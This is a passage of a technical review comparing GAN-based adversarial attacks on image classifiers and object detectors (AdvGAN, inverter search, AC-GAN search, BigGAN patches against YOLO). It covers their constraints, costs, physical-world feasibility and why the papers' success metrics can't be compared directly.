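The table compares the size of these changes when the perturbation uses its full limit everywhere and the patch changes the values it covers by a root-mean-square average of 100. For the inverter method, it includes only the copying error, using the figure of 13 for Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder from tests by Shaar and colleagues.

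| Change to the photograph | Values changed | Largest change allowed | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation with a limit of 8 | 49,152 | 8 | 1,774 |
| Copy made from a code, before any attack | nearly all | 255 | 2,882 |
| Patch of 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 255 | 5,543 |

The patch changes the fewest values but has the greatest L2 length, so whether it counts as a small change depends on the measure. The inverter method would exceed the limit of 8 before the search began, and a GAN from 2017 would probably copy the photograph much less accurately than Stable Diffusion does.

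The AC-GAN search can't use this photograph. The attacker chooses the class "church", and the generator makes a picture of a church that doesn't exist.

### What each attack trains, searches and limits

| | AdvGAN | Inverter method | AC-GAN search | Patch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker trains | A generator and discriminator, against the target | A GAN, then an inverter, without the target | A GAN that takes a class as input, without the target | Nothing, if a trained generator is available |
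| What the attacker searches | The generator's weights, during training only | Codes of 64 or 128 numbers | A code, plus optional pixel noise | A code of 120 numbers for BigGAN |
| Where the search starts | Untrained weights | The code of the given image | A random code and a chosen class | A random code and, for BigGAN, a chosen class |
| What has a limit | The change to the pixels | Nothing fixed, but the search looks for the shortest shift in the code | The shift from the random code, through a penalty | The patch's area and each number in its code |
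| What the result serves | The generator serves many images, each perturbation only one | One image | The result is itself a new image | Many scenes |
| Access to the target | Gradients during training, none afterwards | Labels during every search | Gradients during every search | Gradients, or boxes and scores, during the search, none afterwards |
| Cost per result | About 0.00001 seconds after training | Roughly 155,000 to 620,000 queries for a typical MNIST digit | 100 to 500 gradient steps per attempt | 1,000 passes over 614 photographs |

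AdvGAN needs very little computation per image because nearly all the work happens in training. Searching for a patch takes much more. Hu and colleagues train on batches of eight photographs, so 1,000 passes over 614 photographs require about 77,000 updates of the latent code. The attacker can then use the patch in any number of scenes without further computation, whereas an inverter search can take a similar number of model evaluations to produce a single altered digit.

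A patch works in many scenes only if it was trained on many scenes. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya and colleagues also made patches for one photograph at a time, and there is no particular reason to expect these to work on other photographs.

### The two limits on a patch

A patch has a limited area. In the example, the attacker may change 1,024 of the photograph's 16,384 pixels. This resembles a limit on the L0 measure, which *Adversarial Examples* defines as the number of altered pixels. The patch limit is stricter because the altered pixels must be in one block, whereas an L0 limit would allow them anywhere in the photograph.

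The effectiveness of a patch depends heavily on how much area it may cover. When Hu and colleagues increased the patch's scale relative to the person from 0.05 to 0.3, the smallest and largest they tried, YOLOv4-tiny's AP fell from 95.04 to 1.64 per cent.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary pixel patches on a single street photograph of 416 × 416 pixels. A patch of 80 × 80 pixels, less than 4 per cent of the picture, hid every object from YOLOv3. With a 60 × 60 patch, YOLOv3 still detected one object after 100,000 training steps. The 80 × 80 patch failed when trained at two lower learning rates.

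The other limit applies to the latent code. Hu and colleagues clip each of its 120 numbers, which restricts the combinations of pixel values the patch can have but not the value of any single pixel, so a dog's fur can still be pure white or pure black. Most of the restriction on combinations comes from the generator itself, since 120 numbers can describe only a small part of all possible patches, however loosely the attacker clips them.

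In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that this limited latent space makes it hard to find a patch that is effective, inconspicuous and robust to real-world changes. They were presenting a rival method, but Hu and colleagues had also suspected the latent space when their own patches did badly under rotation and blur.

The limits on area and code are independent. An attacker can print the same dog at twice the width, which quadruples its area without changing its code. The larger print would get the same naturalness score in the surveys by Hu and colleagues. It would probably fool the detector more often, but it would be easier to notice on a shirt.

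### What a latent search stays close to

The inverter method searches close to the code of one particular image, while patch search has no image to stay close to and only has to keep the code where the generator works well.

Suppose a code has two numbers and the inverter maps a photograph to the code (1.8, −0.6). Two other codes, (2.3, −0.6) and (0.1, 0.2), both produce pictures that fool the target. The inverter method chooses (2.3, −0.6) because it is closer to the photograph's code, at a distance of 0.5 rather than 1.88. A patch search that clipped each number to between −1 and 1 would rule out (2.3, −0.6) and could return (0.1, 0.2). Its distance from the photograph's code would not matter, because the patch does not need to resemble the photograph.

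Hu and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by describing the clipping in their introduction as a limit on how far the search moves from its starting point, although their formula clips each number around zero. The AC-GAN search does penalise distance from the starting code, but that code is random, so the penalty keeps the result close to an arbitrary picture of the chosen class.

Moving too far also has different consequences in the two methods. In the inverter method, the target classifies the generated picture itself, so if a church gradually turns into a tower, "tower" becomes the right answer and the attack has failed. In patch search, the target has to find the person wearing the generated picture. If the dog on the shirt turns into an abstract pattern, the detector is still wrong to miss the person, but the patch is no longer disguised as an ordinary picture of a dog.

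In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song and colleagues explain why a short move can be enough to fool a classifier. They apply the reasoning behind FGSM to codes instead of pixels, and assume that the classifier's score is roughly linear in the code:

score(G(z)) ≈ w · z + b

If the 128 weights in w have an average magnitude of 1, changing each number in the code by 0.1 in the right direction moves the score by 12.8.

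The argument assumes an ideal generator that produces an image of the requested class from every code. An AC-GAN can at least approximate this because it takes the class as an input. The generator in the inverter method has no class input, so a small change to the code that changes the classifier's answer may also change what the image shows.

### Pixels, cameras and true labels

AdvGAN, the inverter method and the AC-GAN search all require the attacker to supply the whole image. Someone uploading a file to a website can do this, but it is much less realistic for someone walking past a security camera, who would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model. AdvGAN also needs the finished photograph before it can compute a perturbation. A universal perturbation doesn't depend on the photograph, but the attacker still has to add it to every pixel.

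A camera may not capture a faint perturbation. If the perturbation raises one pixel's value by 8 and lowers the next pixel's by 8, a camera that blends the two records no change. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) say that imperceptible changes quickly lose their effect under physical conditions, and that printing can lose fine detail.

Some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues tested this with a phone camera, and a classifier got a large fraction of the images wrong. But those attackers controlled the whole printed picture. The experiment suggests that someone could attack a system that photographs documents or posters, but it provides little evidence about attacks involving a person in a street.

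Changes to a digit's strokes or a church's roof are coarser than pixel noise. Images from the inverter method or the AC-GAN search might therefore be more likely to still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but neither paper tested this.

Patches suit attacks through a camera because the attacker needs to control only a shirt or a sign. Nguyen and colleagues describe a general scheme in which the attacker simulates camera effects during training, such as changes in brightness or blur, and adds a loss term that keeps the pattern smooth, natural-looking and printable.

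Hu and colleagues (2021) printed their patch at 40 × 30 centimetres. In supplementary tests, the wearer took small steps and turned, and the patch often lowered the detector's confidence below 0.5, the threshold for a detection. Nguyen and colleagues list harder conditions, such as bending cloth, changing light and several cameras at different angles. A patch that works on one camera at two metres may well fail in these conditions.

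The attacks that are hardest to use in front of a camera differ in how much doubt they leave about the true label. AdvGAN's small perturbations leave little. The inverter method and the AC-GAN search can both change what the picture shows, so their results need human labels, which *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* does not include. A patch usually leaves the object recognisable unless it covers the parts that identify it.

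### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

Each attack has its own definition of success. AdvGAN's success rate is the share of given images that receive the chosen wrong label. The inverter search continues until the label changes, so its success rate is almost uninformative, and Zhao and colleagues instead report how far the search went. The AC-GAN rate is the share of finished images in which people see the intended class.

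The published success rates for AC-GAN searches and AdvGAN can't be compared directly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AC-GAN searches fool the classifier, and people confirm the intended class in 510 of those. The published rate would be 510 / 600 = 85 per cent, although only 51 per cent of the attempts worked. AdvGAN's rate counts every attempt but includes no human check.

Average precision (AP) can't be converted directly into an attack success rate, because it also depends on false alarms and on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence. An AP of 8.67 per cent therefore does not mean a success rate of 91.33 per cent. AP without a patch also differs between papers. It is 100 per cent in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but 80.3 per cent for people in those by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, so an AP of 40 per cent is a drop of 60 points in the first paper and about 40 in the second.

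Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran the code by Hu and colleagues but said that a direct comparison was impossible because the two groups place their patches differently.

The human studies differ just as much, because a perfect disguise would get a different score in each:

| Pictures | What people had to judge | Result | Score for a perfect disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN photographs | Which of two pictures looks more realistic | 49.4% chose the altered one | about 50% |
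| Inverter digits made against LeNet | Whether the digit looks handwritten | 71% said yes | unknown, as nobody rated real digits |
| AC-GAN digits | Which of two pictures is generated | 76.8% and 78.2% were right | 50% |
| A BigGAN dog patch | Whether the patch looks natural | 62.5% said yes | 100%, the score of a real dog photograph |

AdvGAN has the lowest number in the table and the best result. Even the two studies that used pairs are hard to compare, because *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* paired each altered photograph with its original, while Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a random real one.

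None of the four papers behind these attacks compares its method with any of the other three. At most, they compare it with an ordinary gradient attack. Song and colleagues ran the best-designed of these comparisons, matching PGD's success rate to that of the AC-GAN search before comparing how realistic the images looked.

The same approach could compare AdvGAN with the AC-GAN search on one digit classifier if the researchers counted every attempt and had people label both sets of pictures. Patches would be harder to include because people would also need to say whether they notice the patch in a scene, and that question makes little sense for a generated digit that fills the whole picture.
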